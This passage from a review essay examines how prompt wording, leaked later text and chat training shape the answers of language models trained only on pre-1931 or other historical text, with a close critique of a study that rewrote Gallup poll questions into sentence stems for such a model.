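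Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, tested how far small models depend on the word meanings of their period. They trained five models from scratch, each on about ten million words of English from successive periods between 1750 and 1940. For comparison, they further trained a present-day model, Llama3-8B, on text from the same five periods. They then removed the last word from dictionary examples and checked which words the models predicted.

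The Llama model adapted for 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" first in a sentence that called for the word in a sense connected with cars, although nobody in that period had a car. The model trained from scratch gave it a low probability. But that model also ranked "silver" fairly high in a sentence about a silver medal, perhaps because "gold" appeared nearby. A model can therefore produce a suitable word without having learned its modern meaning, which makes misreadings harder to notice. Fittschen and colleagues tested which words the models predicted and did not ask for moral judgments.

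### Looking back at 1930

Researchers sometimes begin a prompt with "As a person in 1930" to set the period, but people in 1930 rarely described themselves that way. The phrase is typical of writing about a year from outside it, such as history books and classroom exercises. If later text has leaked into a model's training data, the model may continue with what later writers said about the period. Present-day models have trained on plenty of such writing and may produce a pastiche of the period.

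If no later text has leaked into a model's training data, that data contains almost no writing that looks back on 1930. Most of the older text mentions the year only as a future date, if at all, so a prompt that looks back on 1930 could produce predictions about the future. The model might instead imitate essays on earlier ages, with general remarks on what "the men of that day" believed. Neither kind of answer is the same as an opinion given by a person in 1930.

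Old-fashioned wording can cause the same trouble. *Lüshi-1840* compares its model with an earlier version whose training text contained much more late material. Both were given the opening "The fire-wheel carriage is", which uses a mid-nineteenth-century Chinese word for a train. The earlier version continued "what is now called a train", as a later editor would when explaining an obsolete word. The newer model gave the reason for the name, "because it has the force of fire". This was one of two prompts chosen from fourteen for illustration, and the models differed in other ways too, so the example only shows what can happen. It is still a reason to avoid filling a prompt with quaint words, since some old words appear most often in later books that explain them.

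Research on labels suggests that a date works better in a form that appeared in the model's training data. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained one model with a web address in front of most of its documents and compared it with an ordinary model. They put invented addresses, such as one for a quiz site, in front of test questions. The average score of the model trained with addresses rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's hardly changed, from 55.7 to 55.8. Labels can also affect ordinary models, since putting Wikipedia's address in front made both models produce less toxic text, though the reduction was larger in the one trained with addresses.

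For talkie, a newspaper's date line is probably a better clue than a description of a person in 1930, because newspapers printed date lines. Builders could also attach a date to every document during training. But in experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden properties from short prompts, though longer prompts largely closed the gap. A one-sentence moral question without its date would be difficult for a model trained this way.

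### What chat training adds

Chat training can bring present-day habits into a model's answers, however the question is worded. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) say that a base model can simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it holds for talkie, a character that Claude's ratings and conversations helped form answers even the questions written in perfect period English.

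Chat training can also make a model less sensitive to wording, which complicates testing. After van Adrichem and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B to follow instructions, all ten of their prompts produced the same year, 2023. When they first removed every training example containing a number of 1000 or more, the prompts still all produced one year, 2021. If talkie's chat version gives the same verdict whether a prompt uses period or modern wording, modern wording might have no effect on it, or chat training might have fixed the verdict beforehand.

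In another version, the team added 200 to every year in the training examples. The model then gave 2223 as the current year, but its verb tenses still implied 2022. Chat training might likewise change a cutoff model's stated opinions but leave older assumptions in its reasons, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Luo and colleagues took the wording of their chat-training responses from old documents. This should keep modern words out of the training, but the responses could still express modern judgments, since most present-day opinions about marriage or punishment can be put into words from before 1913.

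### Telling the explanations apart

If modern wording changes a verdict, the change alone doesn't show why. But the possible explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers could test.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked later text | Approval can go beyond anything in the period's own writing, and reasons may mention later events or ideas | Ask a similar model with cleaner text; the effect should shrink |
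| Text from the latest decades | Answers move toward the views of those decades and no further | Ask a similar model that stops before those decades; the effect should disappear |
| An evaluative word | The verdict follows the word, whether the word is old or new | Use a word with the opposite force, then a period word with the same force |
| An older meaning | The verdict can move in either direction, and the reason concerns another subject | Replace the term with a plain description of the act |
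| A retrospective setting | The reply makes general remarks about what people of the time believed | Replace the setting with an ordinary date line |
| Chat training | Present-day leanings appear in every wording | Give the same prompts to the base model |

Leaked text and text from the latest decades are the hardest causes to separate. A reformer writing in 1925 might approve of birth control as warmly as a magazine writer in 1975, so a strongly approving answer does not prove a leak. Comparing models that differ only in where their training text ends would help separate the two causes. *Lüshi-1840* describes three small models that differ only in their training text. Adding later court records led the model to give later events a higher probability, and the difference began in the 1820s, the decade in which the added records start. A similar series of English models could show which decades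 a modern phrase draws on. The Ranke-4B family, which has several cutoffs, might already be suitable.

A program that estimates the date of a text from its style could provide further evidence. *Chronologic* uses 66,000 passages, 2,000 for each decade from the 1700s to the 2020s, for such a predictor. If a modern phrase in the prompt makes the replies both more approving and more recent in style, a shift between periods becomes a more likely explanation. But *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) notes that its own predictor had learned only to estimate dates, not to distinguish authentic passages from anachronistic ones. Such a predictor might therefore assign a present-day opinion written in 1920s prose to the 1920s.

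It makes sense to check for misread terms first, because a model that misreads a term answers a different question, and its verdict can't help with the other checks. Replacing one word may still change several things at once. Rewriting "wrong" as "problematic", for example, adds a clue about the date, weakens the condemnation and introduces a word that meant something else in 1930. A different verdict would show that the wording mattered, but finding out why would take further versions of the question.

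## What users have seen when questioning historical models

When talkie came out in April 2026, the historian Benjamin Breen asked it "what year is it?" 100 times. He reported in Res Obscura that the median answer was around 1860, about seventy years before the model's training text ends. Much of what is known about how wording affects cutoff models comes from exchanges like this, posted by users and builders. Most are single replies, and hardly anyone has reworded a question and asked it again.

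### Which year an answer comes from

Breen also describes two answers about who the current president of the United States was. One was Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930. The other was James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him, which fits only the months between Lincoln's nomination in May 1860 and his inauguration in March 1861.

If a question contains no date, talkie may answer as if it were 1860. It is less clear why, but the old etiquette manuals used in chat training may contribute. Asking the base model the same question would test this, but Breen does not report doing so. He also used only one wording, and asking the model to date a letter or a newspaper might have given a different median.

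Users who asked about other subjects got answers that fit other decades. When asked who ruled India, talkie named George V, who came to the throne in 1910. One user reported that it discussed European politics as if the year were about 1900 and showed no knowledge of the Great Depression. Another user posted a passage from the model on share prices that mentioned "the break in Wall Street", the setback of 1930 and hopes of a recovery. The wording of the first user's question may explain the difference, because "the Great Depression" became the usual name for the slump only later. That user did not post the question, so this explanation cannot be checked.

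These replies suggest that talkie's answers do not all reflect the same point in time. Its answer to a question about marriage might reflect a different decade than its answer to one about banking, and asking it what year it is would not reveal this.

Breen also deliberately tried to get poems in the styles of different periods by changing how he worded his requests. One request produced rhymed verse in the manner of Tennyson, which he attributed to the capital D in "Discoveries". A more modern request produced a poem closer in style to the 1920s, which talkie presented as coming from the *New York Times*. A request in an eighteenth-century tone produced a more traditional rhyme scheme. He had little success getting earlier styles, probably because the training text contains so little early modern English.

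Breen shows one poem for each request, and he judged the poems' dates himself, knowing what he had asked for. He also changed the vocabulary and tone of the requests along with the capital letter, so the capital letter may have had little effect on the poems.

*Wieszcz-XIX*, the paper on Polish models trained on text up to 1918, gives firmer evidence that a prompt affects style. Polish printers of that period used both *-cya* and *-cja* in words such as *komisya*, and later printers used only *-cja*. After neutral period prompts, the largest model used the *-cja* type of spelling in 27 percent of the words that allowed a choice. Szymon Kocur, who built the models, then put four newspaper passages containing only the *-cya* type before the same prompts, and the figure fell to 3 percent. The result comes from a count over many passages, but it concerns spelling, which a model can copy without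 changing anything else about its answer.

### Words taken in another sense

One user asked talkie about the future of computers. It replied that they might find steady work in offices, probably from ten to six. A computer in 1930 was usually a person who did calculations for a living. The user then typed "and digital computers?", and talkie replied that these "perform their operations by means of the fingers alone" and would work in private houses. "Digital" could mean "of the fingers", and the reply fits that meaning.

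Another user asked for advice on "programming my computer". This time talkie explained how to set the instrument level and slide an index to zero, as if the computer were a slide rule or a mechanical calculator. Whether "computer" meant a person or a device apparently depended on the words around it.

In both cases the reply revealed the misreading, which a one-word answer would not have done. If the user had asked whether digital computers were good for society, and talkie had answered "yes", the answer would have looked like foresight.

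Willison's request for an SVG of a pelican went wrong in a different way. "SVG" had no older meaning, so talkie could base its reply only on the rest of the sentence. The date in the reply, 1860, is also Breen's median year, but with only one reply this could easily be a coincidence.

Somebody also asked, in words that a reader in 1930 would have understood, whether machines "powered by electricity" might one day do the calculations "that computers do today". Talkie answered that this was possible but unlikely, since people would always have to check the machines' work. A user continued the conversation by describing electrical relays and George Boole's algebra, which uses only two values. Talkie then answered that a nearly perfect calculating machine was possible in theory, but that it would cost too much and nobody would be found to work it.

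This is the closest the posted exchanges come to asking one question in both present-day and period wording. The reply to the period wording was an intelligible opinion about electronic computing, while the reply to the present-day wording described people counting on their fingers. However, the opinion was a forecast, not a moral judgment, and each wording was tried only once. The concession about relays also suggests a risk in arguing with a model before asking for its verdict, because the arguments become part of the prompt.

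A model can misinterpret a phrase even when every word in it is familiar. Kocur gave his largest Polish model eight prompts whose natural answers date from after 1918. The model dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently interpreting this as a union of dynasties, and placed the Warsaw Uprising of 1944 in 1830 and 1831, the years of an earlier uprising. Similarly, a model asked a moral question about "marriage equality" might discuss whether husband and wife should come from the same social class.

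A word can also have more than one meaning within a model's own period. Luo and colleagues asked the chat-trained TypewriterLM for the meanings of nine words that changed during the Industrial Revolution, using the same question each time. It described "train" as railway cars behind a locomotive and "wheel" as a disk turned by a locomotive. But it described "coach" as a horse-drawn vehicle and "matches" as the act of matching things in competition, without mentioning the kind that light fires. The team calls this a preliminary exploration, and it suggests that a researcher can't assume the model will use the sense current in the last years before its cutoff, even for a common word.

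### A period phrase and a neutral opening

The samples from *Wieszcz-XIX* described in the first section suggest that period wording also has risks. The phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" led one of the models to produce antisemitic text, while a neutral newspaper opening led only to ordinary news.

Each of these is a single sample, and the two prompts differ in topic, so comparing them can't show what effect the phrasing had. Writers who spoke of a "Jewish question" often treated the presence of Jews as a problem to be solved, and the phrase may have made a continuation in that spirit more likely. Testing this would require many samples from the original prompt and many from a plainer opening on the same subject, such as "The Jews of Galicia".

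Kocur had his largest model write 2,577 continuations of neutral prompts, which he took from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group. About 12 percent of the continuations, 320 in all, mentioned such a group. He read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. If those 32 are typical, a little over 1 percent of all the continuations are prejudiced, but with so few read, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3 percent. He made no such count for prompts that name a group, so the two kinds of prompt can't be compared.

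The counts also depend on the judge. Kocur gave five present-day language models his written definition of prejudice and an earlier version of the flagged set, which had 301 continuations. The share each model labeled prejudiced ranged from 6 to 40 percent. If a researcher uses only one such judge to compare two wordings, the result could depend more on the judge than on the prompts.

### What ordinary users ask

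Historians and engineers tend to test these models with odd requests, so the study by Yakura and colleagues gives a better idea of what other people type. The 121 participants assigned to talkie could question it freely, and they often asked about women, race, homosexuality, religion and immigration. The paper's examples include "Is homosexuality permitted?", "Are women considered equal to men in society?" and "Do you believe that every race is equal?"

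These questions are short and plain, and most of their words were in use by 1930, but they call for different kinds of answers. "Is homosexuality permitted?" sounds like a question about law or custom. In 1930 the law in England and most of the United States punished sex between men, so "no" would be a correct report, even from somebody who thought the law cruel. The question about women is about what society thinks. Only the question about race is about the model's own belief, and "equal" could mean equal in legal rights, ability or worth before God. A person in 1930 might have answered differently depending on the meaning.

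Participants knew they were talking to a historical model and seem to have chosen subjects on which they expected it to differ from them. People assigned to the present-day model more often asked about the general principles behind its answers. The questions put to the historical model therefore show what people want to know about the past, and are a poor sample of the moral questions people asked each other in 1930.

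Participants often complained that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups more harshly. If the complaint is accurate, the wording of a question could matter a lot, because present-day questions about morals often use abstract terms such as "equality" and "rights". A researcher who asked only about principles might find talkie surprisingly modern. The pattern could arise without any later text or present-day influence, because many writers before 1931 praised equality in general but denied it to particular people, and a model trained on their work could do the same.

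Yakura and colleagues do not print the replies that led to these complaints. One author read all the conversations, grouped them by topic and counted the participants who raised each topic, but the paper does not give the count for this complaint. No second reader checked the grouping, and the team uses the conversations only as context for its measured results.

### Whether any moral verdict moved

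Prompt wording affected the style of Breen's poems and the meaning talkie gave to "computer". No logged exchange shows present-day wording shifting a model's moral judgment toward present-day views.

The closest case is a reply from an early version of TypewriterLM, whose training text was supposed to end in 1913. Luo and colleagues asked whether it knew of the event "Civil Rights Act abolishes segregation in the USA". The reply gave the correct year, 1964, and described the act favorably in the language of a much later period, saying that it had "expanded freedom of choice" by removing barriers to services and schools. The team identified the journal of the House of Representatives as a probable source. The catalog dated the whole series by its first volume, from 1789, so volumes from the 1960s or later could pass the date filter.

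The question named the act and stated what it did, which may well have led the model to draw on the leaked volume. But the team was testing for knowledge of events and did not ask about segregation in the language of 1913, so there is no answer to a period-worded question to compare with this one. The later version of the model did not reproduce the reply exactly.

Naming a later event seldom brought out leaked text like this. Luo and colleagues asked talkie's chat version about 1,025 events from after 1930, using the same form of prompt. In 0.9 percent of cases the reply added correct information that was not in the question, and none of those replies also gave the right year. For the released versions of TypewriterLM, the share was between 0.3 and 0.6 percent. The test covers events only, and the team warns that leaked social values would be harder to detect, because someone has to elicit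 particular answers and judge them.

Modern words in a prompt don't always bring out later knowledge, even when a model has it. *Lüshi-1840* reports tests on an earlier Classical Chinese model whose training text was meant to end in 1840 but contained much later material. One prompt listed the names of successive emperors' reigns up to the one current in 1840. The model's most likely next character, at about 14 percent, was the first character of the reign name that followed in 1851. Another prompt led up to the same name and included a title that the court gave the dead emperor only in 1850, but the character was about a hundred times less likely. The familiar form of the list probably mattered more than the later title.

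A sympathetic question doesn't guarantee a sympathetic answer either. The user who asked talkie about the ruler of India also asked whether India would "ever be free", which implies that it was not free and perhaps that it ought to be. Talkie's answer was that India would certainly never be free from British rule, and that most of its people were perfectly contented. The answer repeated the word "free" but contradicted what the question implied. Without an answer to a more neutral question, such as whether British rule in India would last, it is impossible to tell whether the word affected the answer.

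## Rewriting opinion-poll questions for a 1930 model

Yakura and colleagues needed moral questions that talkie and GPT-5.5 could both answer, and whose answers members of the public could try to guess. In an appendix to their September 2026 paper, they explain how they turned several hundred survey questions into twelve unfinished sentences, and which sentences failed along the way. Nobody else seems to have described writing moral questions for a cutoff model in as much detail. But the team never ran the study with the original questions, so it's still unknown how the rewriting affected the answers.

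### Choosing twelve questions

The team started with two pools of wordings, the larger of which held about 420. Some of these came from a collection of repeated survey questions that the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert had used to study the belief that morals are declining. The rest were Gallup questions first asked between 1935 and 1969. The team relied mainly on the Gallup questions because most questions in the psychologists' collection ask whether some behavior is more common than it was ten years ago, which a model can't answer.

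The smaller pool held 44 questions from the General Social Survey. The survey has too many questions to read through, so the team ranked them by how much the share of people agreeing had changed between the first and most recent times each was asked, and kept the one with the largest change in each subject category. This made the two models more likely to disagree, because a model trained on old text will probably differ from a present-day one on subjects where Americans have changed their minds since the 1970s.

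The team then used six rules to decide which questions to keep. They applied the rules to the exact wording of each question, since a question on a moral topic can still be factual.

| Rule | Question that raised the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model with no knowledge of later events can answer it | Approval of a 1954 Supreme Court decision | Rewritten to ask about teaching children of different races in the same schools |
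| It asks for an evaluation, not a fact, a report or a prediction | Whether smoking is a cause of lung cancer; whether the person went to church in the last seven days; whether government lotteries would encourage gambling | All three fail |
| The unfinished sentence contains no explicit moral word | A 1969 question on whether relations before marriage are wrong | "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married is" |
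| Readers in 1930 and today would both recognize what it describes | A 1936 question about "the birth control movement" | "For married couples to use means to limit the number of their children is" |
| The model replies with a verdict | Sentences that begin with the amount a government spends | The model replied with a size, such as "large" |
| The study's ethics approval covers it | None printed | |

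The second rule keeps changes in knowledge from looking like changes in morals. Newport, Moore and Saad, in *Long-Term Gallup Poll Trends*, report that in January 1954, 41 percent of Americans thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer. By 1999 more than nine in ten did, because people had learned more about medicine.

A rewrite can lose part of the original question, as the school example shows. The Palimpsest's *Gallups galore*, a selection from the published volumes of Gallup results, includes a 1959 poll in which 59 percent approved of the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools. Some of them may have approved out of respect for the Court, whatever they thought of mixed schools. The rewritten sentence, about teaching the children together, leaves the Court out. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the poll result is then "one step removed" from their sentence, which they did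 not use in the end.

Two authors separately rated the remaining questions for how moral they were and how well they suited a model of pre-1930 text, then settled disagreements by discussion. That left 41 questions. The team used twelve of them, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey, but does not explain how it chose them. Seven concern sex and the family: wives who work for pay, birth control, abortion, spanking, sex before marriage, same-sex relations and interracial marriage. The other five are about the death penalty, euthanasia, police permits for buying guns, women in high political office, and employing an openly homosexual teacher.

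Pollsters asked about all of these subjects after talkie's training text had ended, and the subjects still interest people now. The rules nearly guarantee this, because a question had to matter in both periods. In 1930 the sale of alcohol was illegal throughout the United States, and Americans argued about it constantly. Gallup still asked about national prohibition in 1942, but none of the twelve sentences is about alcohol. The team describes the set as a sample of contested moral positions and warns against treating it as a neutral sample of moral topics.

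### Turning questions into unfinished sentences

The team turned each Gallup question into an unfinished sentence about the same act, adding no new vocabulary and stopping just before the evaluative word. They wrote two to five versions of each sentence and tried them on the model at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model always give its most probable continuation. They checked that the completion was grammatical, that the sentence still described the same act, and that readers in both periods would understand it.

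The rewritten version of Gallup's 1936 question about working wives replaces "earning money in business or industry" with "taking a paying job", and describes the husband as one who "can already support the household" instead of "capable of supporting her". The new sentence starts with "A married woman" and leaves a blank after "is" for the verdict, followed by "because" and a blank for the reason.

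This example breaks the rule against new vocabulary by adding "paying job", "household" and "already". "Already" could affect the answer, since it hints that the wife's wages are unnecessary, whereas Gallup said only that the husband was capable of supporting her. The new sentence is also ambiguous, because the answer can describe either the act or the woman. "Unwise" probably describes the act, but "ambitious" describes the woman, and a researcher would have to decide whether it counts as approval.

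Three sentences needed more than one attempt. The model treated "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as being about childbirth, which is how most pregnancies end, so the team changed the phrase to "deliberately end a pregnancy". If they had looked only at whether the verdict was favorable, they might have recorded approval of childbirth as approval of abortion. The added word may itself affect the model's answers, since "deliberately" often appears in accounts of crimes.

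Sentences about public relief, the welfare payments of the time, failed because they began with the amount spent. A natural completion is "large," which doesn't indicate whether the spending was right. One version of the sentence about married women's work had an "-ing" form as its subject, and the model completed it with a verb under every prompt the team tried. The team concluded that the problem was the sentence, not the instructions around it.

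These three failures are the study's clearest evidence that small changes of wording affect a cutoff model. They were easy to notice because the completions made no sense as verdicts, and none of them involved modern wording pulling a verdict toward the present. A wording that changed a verdict from "wrong" to "right" would have passed the checks for grammar, meaning and intelligibility. Counting unused drafts, the team had at least two versions of each of the twelve sentences and could have run a small experiment to look for such changes, but it doesn't report whether different versions of a sentence led to different verdicts.

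A sentence can also make sense in both periods but mean something different in each. The team worded its question on interracial marriage as "Marriage between a man and woman of different races is". Gallup's 1958 question referred to marriage "between white and colored people". In 1930, people often used "race" for groups such as the Irish or the Italians, so the team's sentence could cover a marriage between an Englishwoman and an Italian. Gallup's phrase sounds offensive today, but it would probably have made it clearer to talkie which marriages the question was about.

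### Getting a verdict and a reason

At first the team had the model continue from the word "because", but it tended to repeat its verdict as its reason, saying in effect that a thing was wrong because it was wrong. Telling the model to avoid this didn't help, but replacing "because" with "The reason is that" did. The team does not explain why. One possible explanation is that in ordinary prose the words after "because" often do little more than restate a judgment, while a sentence beginning "The reason is that" usually adds something new.

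They settled on two separate calls to the model for each answer. In the first, the unfinished sentence followed the instruction "Complete the sentence with a judgment in one word". The second gave the model the sentence with its verdict filled in, followed by "The reason is that", and asked for at most twelve words. Participants saw the two parts joined by "because" again. In one answer, talkie called the death penalty for murder "justifiable" because the crime is so dreadful that no punishment could be too severe.

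Splitting the task removed the circularity but made the reasons less useful as evidence. A reason is often the best clue to which question a model has answered, but here the model generated it in a second call, after processing the sentence again alongside the verdict. If the model misinterpreted the sentence in the first call but not in the second, it would generate a sensible reason for a verdict that was about something else.

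Neither call mentioned a date, a publication or a kind of writer. When Breen asked talkie what year it was without giving any such clue, its median answer was around 1860, so some of the verdicts may reflect the nineteenth century more than 1930.

The team drew 25 answers for each sentence at temperature 1, where the model picks words at random according to their probabilities. They also took one answer at temperature 0 as a reproducible reference. There was a most common verdict, but the reasons almost never repeated.

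Twenty-five draws will show which way a model leans if the leaning is strong. But if 15 of them condemned a practice, the model's true rate of condemnation could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 77 percent. The team doesn't print the counts for each sentence, but it describes talkie's answers on euthanasia and physical discipline as two-sided. Participants saw only one side, which for physical discipline was that striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse".

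The team applied eight criteria in a fixed order to the sampled answers to pick the one that participants would try to guess. An answer had to be coherent, say something and not be circular. The team then looked for the majority verdict, words that people understand today and reasons that a participant might guess, and only then for brevity. They did not edit the answers.

One of the chosen verdicts is hardly a moral judgment. Talkie's answer on marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". That is a claim about how such marriages turn out, and the team had rejected a question about lotteries because it asked people to predict consequences. The answer does reflect a hostile attitude, but someone could believe that such marriages usually fail because of other people's prejudice and still see nothing wrong with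 them.

### What the two models answered

Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve sentences. Because of how the team chose the General Social Survey questions, this is weak evidence of how often the two models would disagree on moral questions in general.

GPT-5.5 also had to be made to take sides. In 94 of 300 initial draws, it gave a verdict on the question instead of taking a position, as someone does when calling a matter "contested". The team then restricted its first answer to favorable or unfavorable. They also chose its verdict words from those it had used for each sentence, so that no word appeared twice in the set. They did neither with talkie, and they acknowledge that the two procedures therefore differed.

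They don't report which sentences those 94 draws came from. At 25 draws per sentence, 94 could be nearly all the draws for four of the twelve sentences. If they were concentrated that way, several of the ten disagreements were between talkie's view and a present-day model that mostly didn't choose.

Each of the 240 participants in the experiment guessed how one of the models had completed four of the sentences. On a seven-point scale, the gap participants perceived between today's morals and those of a century ago narrowed by 0.79 points more for those assigned to talkie than for those assigned to GPT-5.5 (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15).

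### Comparing talkie with old polls

Yakura and colleagues set four requirements for studies of this kind. One of them, historical grounding, concerns what text the model's picture of a period rests on and how its positions compare with outside evidence. They compared talkie's majority verdicts with the oldest available poll result for each of the eight Gallup questions and found that five pointed in the same direction. They had not used the polls to choose the questions or the answers, so the agreement did not result from those choices. But coin tosses would match at least five of the eight polls about 36 percent of the time. Talkie was also divided on two of the eight subjects, and a new set of draws could change its majority on either.

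The team gets five matches out of seven without the abortion question, so abortion was one of the three mismatches. They have a good reason for leaving it out. In 1962, Gallup asked about an Arizona woman who had taken thalidomide, a drug linked to birth defects, and had gone to Sweden for a legal abortion. Gallup (2018) reports that 52 percent thought she had done the right thing and 32 percent the wrong thing. The unfinished sentence covers any woman and any reason, so a person could easily approve of her abortion but disapprove of abortion in general.

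The team prints talkie's answers for only two subjects on which Gallup's reports give a clear early result. Talkie supports the death penalty, as did 59 percent of respondents in a 1936 poll, with 38 percent against, according to Gallup's *In U.S., Support for Death Penalty Falls to 39-Year Low* (2011). Its answer on interracial marriage agrees with a 1958 poll in which 4 percent approved, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*. The team doesn't print talkie's answer on married women's work, which is the study's main example of rewriting.

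Some of the polls were taken decades after 1930. The question about relations before marriage dates from 1969, when two-thirds of Americans disapproved, by Gallup's account. If talkie's answers differed from a poll taken that late, the model might be a poor guide to its period, or opinion might have changed since 1930. Yakura and colleagues write that no survey from the 1930s exists for these subjects, but at least four of the eight have one from 1936: married women's work, birth control, the death penalty and euthanasia. *Americans' Attitudes Toward Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide, 1936-2002* (Allen, Chavez and colleagues, 2006) tracks opinion on euthanasia from that year onward. Yakura and colleagues presumably mean that no poll predates talkie's cutoff.

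Even a poll from 1936 may not show what people thought in 1930. In Gallup's 1936 poll, 18 percent approved of wives working and 72 percent disapproved. According to Gallup's *A Sea Change in Support for Working Women*, George Gallup later suggested that the Depression might have lowered approval, because women would have been competing with men for scarce jobs. Talkie's training text comes mostly from before the Depression.

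The team also misnames its source, calling the polls of 1936 to 1969 the Gallup World Poll, which Gallup created in 2005. The older series is the Gallup Poll, whose first official question Newport and colleagues date to September 1935. The mistake doesn't affect the results, but anyone who looks for the old questions in the World Poll won't find them. It could also mislead readers about whose opinions these were. The World Poll covers more than 160 countries, while the old results come from Americans, and talkie learned from English-language text in general.

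### Which talkie answered, and how the team chose its replies

Another requirement is temporal integrity, which means the cutoff must hold in the complete system that people use, not only in the base model. Talkie has a base version and a chat version, and Yakura and colleagues contradict themselves about which one they used. When describing how they collected the answers, they say the model has no instruction tuning and cannot be instructed, which fits the base version. Elsewhere they call the system that participants used instruction-tuned, and participants did hold conversations with it.

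The team may have used one version of the model for the twelve answers and the other for the conversations. This needs clarifying because present-day Claude models helped train the chat version. If that version gave the verdicts, present-day influence could have reached them however carefully the team worded the sentences. The requirement also includes testing the complete system for later knowledge, and the team reports no such test of its own setup.

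The team asks researchers to report how they obtained and selected the answers that people see, which it calls interaction specification. The study does this well, setting out its criteria and describing its failures. But the criteria favor present-day ways of thinking, because they made the team less likely to select an answer whose reasoning would baffle a reader in 2026, even though such an answer might be the best evidence of how differently people once thought. Participants predicted talkie's answers almost as well as GPT-5.5's, scoring 4.27 out of 5 on average against 4.43. They had three attempts, with feedback after each, but the team's preference for answers that people could guess may also have helped.

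Selecting answers this way makes talkie look more familiar, but choosing questions on which opinion has changed has the opposite effect. Readers can't tell from the study which effect is larger.

The remaining requirement, comparative attribution, concerns what a difference between two models can prove. GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, training and style as well as in the dates of its text. The team acknowledges this and suggests comparing talkie with its modern twin, which would also be useful for studying prompts. If both models gave the same verdict on one of the sentences, the wording might be steering them, and if they disagreed, the difference would be easier to attribute to their training text.

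### The missing original questions

The team reworded the poll questions for talkie, so when it compares talkie's verdict with a poll, it compares answers to two different questions. Pollsters were more careful to keep their wording the same. Our World in Data's *What percentage of the US public approves of working wives* (2017) shows that between 1972 and 1998 the General Social Survey asked almost exactly Gallup's question about married women, adding only "or disapprove". People therefore answered nearly the same question for six decades, and approval had reached 81 percent by 1998, according to Gallup.

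The team had good reasons to change the form of the questions, since a base model may continue a question with another question, and a sentence to complete gives participants and models the same task. But it could have kept more of Gallup's words. A sentence could include "earning money in business or industry" and "capable of supporting her" and still stop before giving an opinion. Comparing that wording with the published one would show the effect of the new vocabulary, and comparing it with Gallup's question, put to the chat version, would show the effect of the new form.

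Records of the original wording also differ. The Palimpsest prints a shorter question for 1936, on whether a married woman should "earn money if she has a husband capable of supporting her", with 18 percent answering yes and 82 percent no. This version leaves out "business or industry" and asks what a wife should do, not whether the respondent approves. Both records show a large majority against wives working, but a model might respond differently to the two wordings.

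A third option would be to take the wording from writing of the period. Coyle (1928), a book on working wives from the Young Women's Christian Association's press, has a chapter called "The Double Salary—Is It a Necessity?" and quotes a magazine piece, "Meditations of a Wage-Earning Wife". Gallup's pollsters and the 2026 team both wrote after talkie's training text ends, so phrases like these are more likely than their wording to make the model draw on the discussions it learned from.

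The team had already used a method that could measure such differences. In an analysis of participants' guesses, they applied likelihood scoring with talkie's base version and calculated the average surprise per token:

average surprise = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | stem, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the completion, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gives that token after the stem and the tokens before it. To check the twelve items, the team attached completions to the wrong stems. Average surprise rose from 4.605 to 5.373, so a typical token became a little less than half as probable.

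Replacing "business or industry" with "a paying job" is a much smaller change than exchanging a sentence about murder for one about marriage. But the same calculation would work as a simple paired-wording test, showing the probability talkie assigns to "right" and "wrong" after each wording, without anybody having to choose among its replies.

### The openly homosexual teacher

Of the twelve subjects, the openly homosexual teacher fits the team's rules least well. The team doesn't print the unfinished sentence or talkie's answer, but it says that three of its four General Social Survey sentences keep the survey's main phrase. This one may therefore follow the survey's long-running question about whether a man who admits that he is a homosexual should be allowed to teach in a college. If so, the sentence is somewhat closer to 1930 than the team's summary suggests, because "admits" implies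 that homosexuality is something to confess, while "openly" implies that the man has no reason to hide it.

The fourth rule in the table requires a sentence to describe something that readers in 1930 and today would both recognize, "so that neither is answering a different question". Both versions probably meet the first half of the rule, since a 1930 reader who knew the word "homosexual" could imagine such a man teaching a class.

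It is much harder to argue that both readers would be answering the same question. A reader today would mainly be deciding whether an employer may treat a gay teacher differently from anyone else. A reader in 1930 would see a man who had virtually admitted to conduct that was a crime in England and in every American state, and would be deciding whether to leave him in charge of young people.

The team handled the birth control movement by describing the practice instead, and it could do the same here by describing a schoolteacher who has relations with other men. Talkie would handle that wording more easily, but it describes conduct, while the survey question is about how a man describes himself. The team's rule is to drop a question that has no suitable restatement, and on a strict reading it should have dropped this one.

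A different wording would probably not have reversed the verdict, since most writing published before 1931 condemned such a man however it described him. It could still change what the verdict is about.

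## Experiments on when an answer reads as imitation of the past

Asking a present-day chatbot to answer as if it were 1930 is much easier than training a language model from scratch. The usual complaint is that the answers are pastiche, which imitates a period by exaggerating its best-known features. Breen writes in Res Obscura that a chatbot told to act like Lincoln will add some old-fashioned diction but remains a chatbot of 2026 "underneath the top hat". Researchers have tested how far this is true, and some also gave the same tests to cutoff models.

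### Continuing a book from 1913

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914. Their prompts stated the book's year and asked for at least 200 more words in the same style. One version of the test included a single period passage, and another included twenty. They also tested GPT-1914, a small cutoff model of their own with 774 million parameters, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

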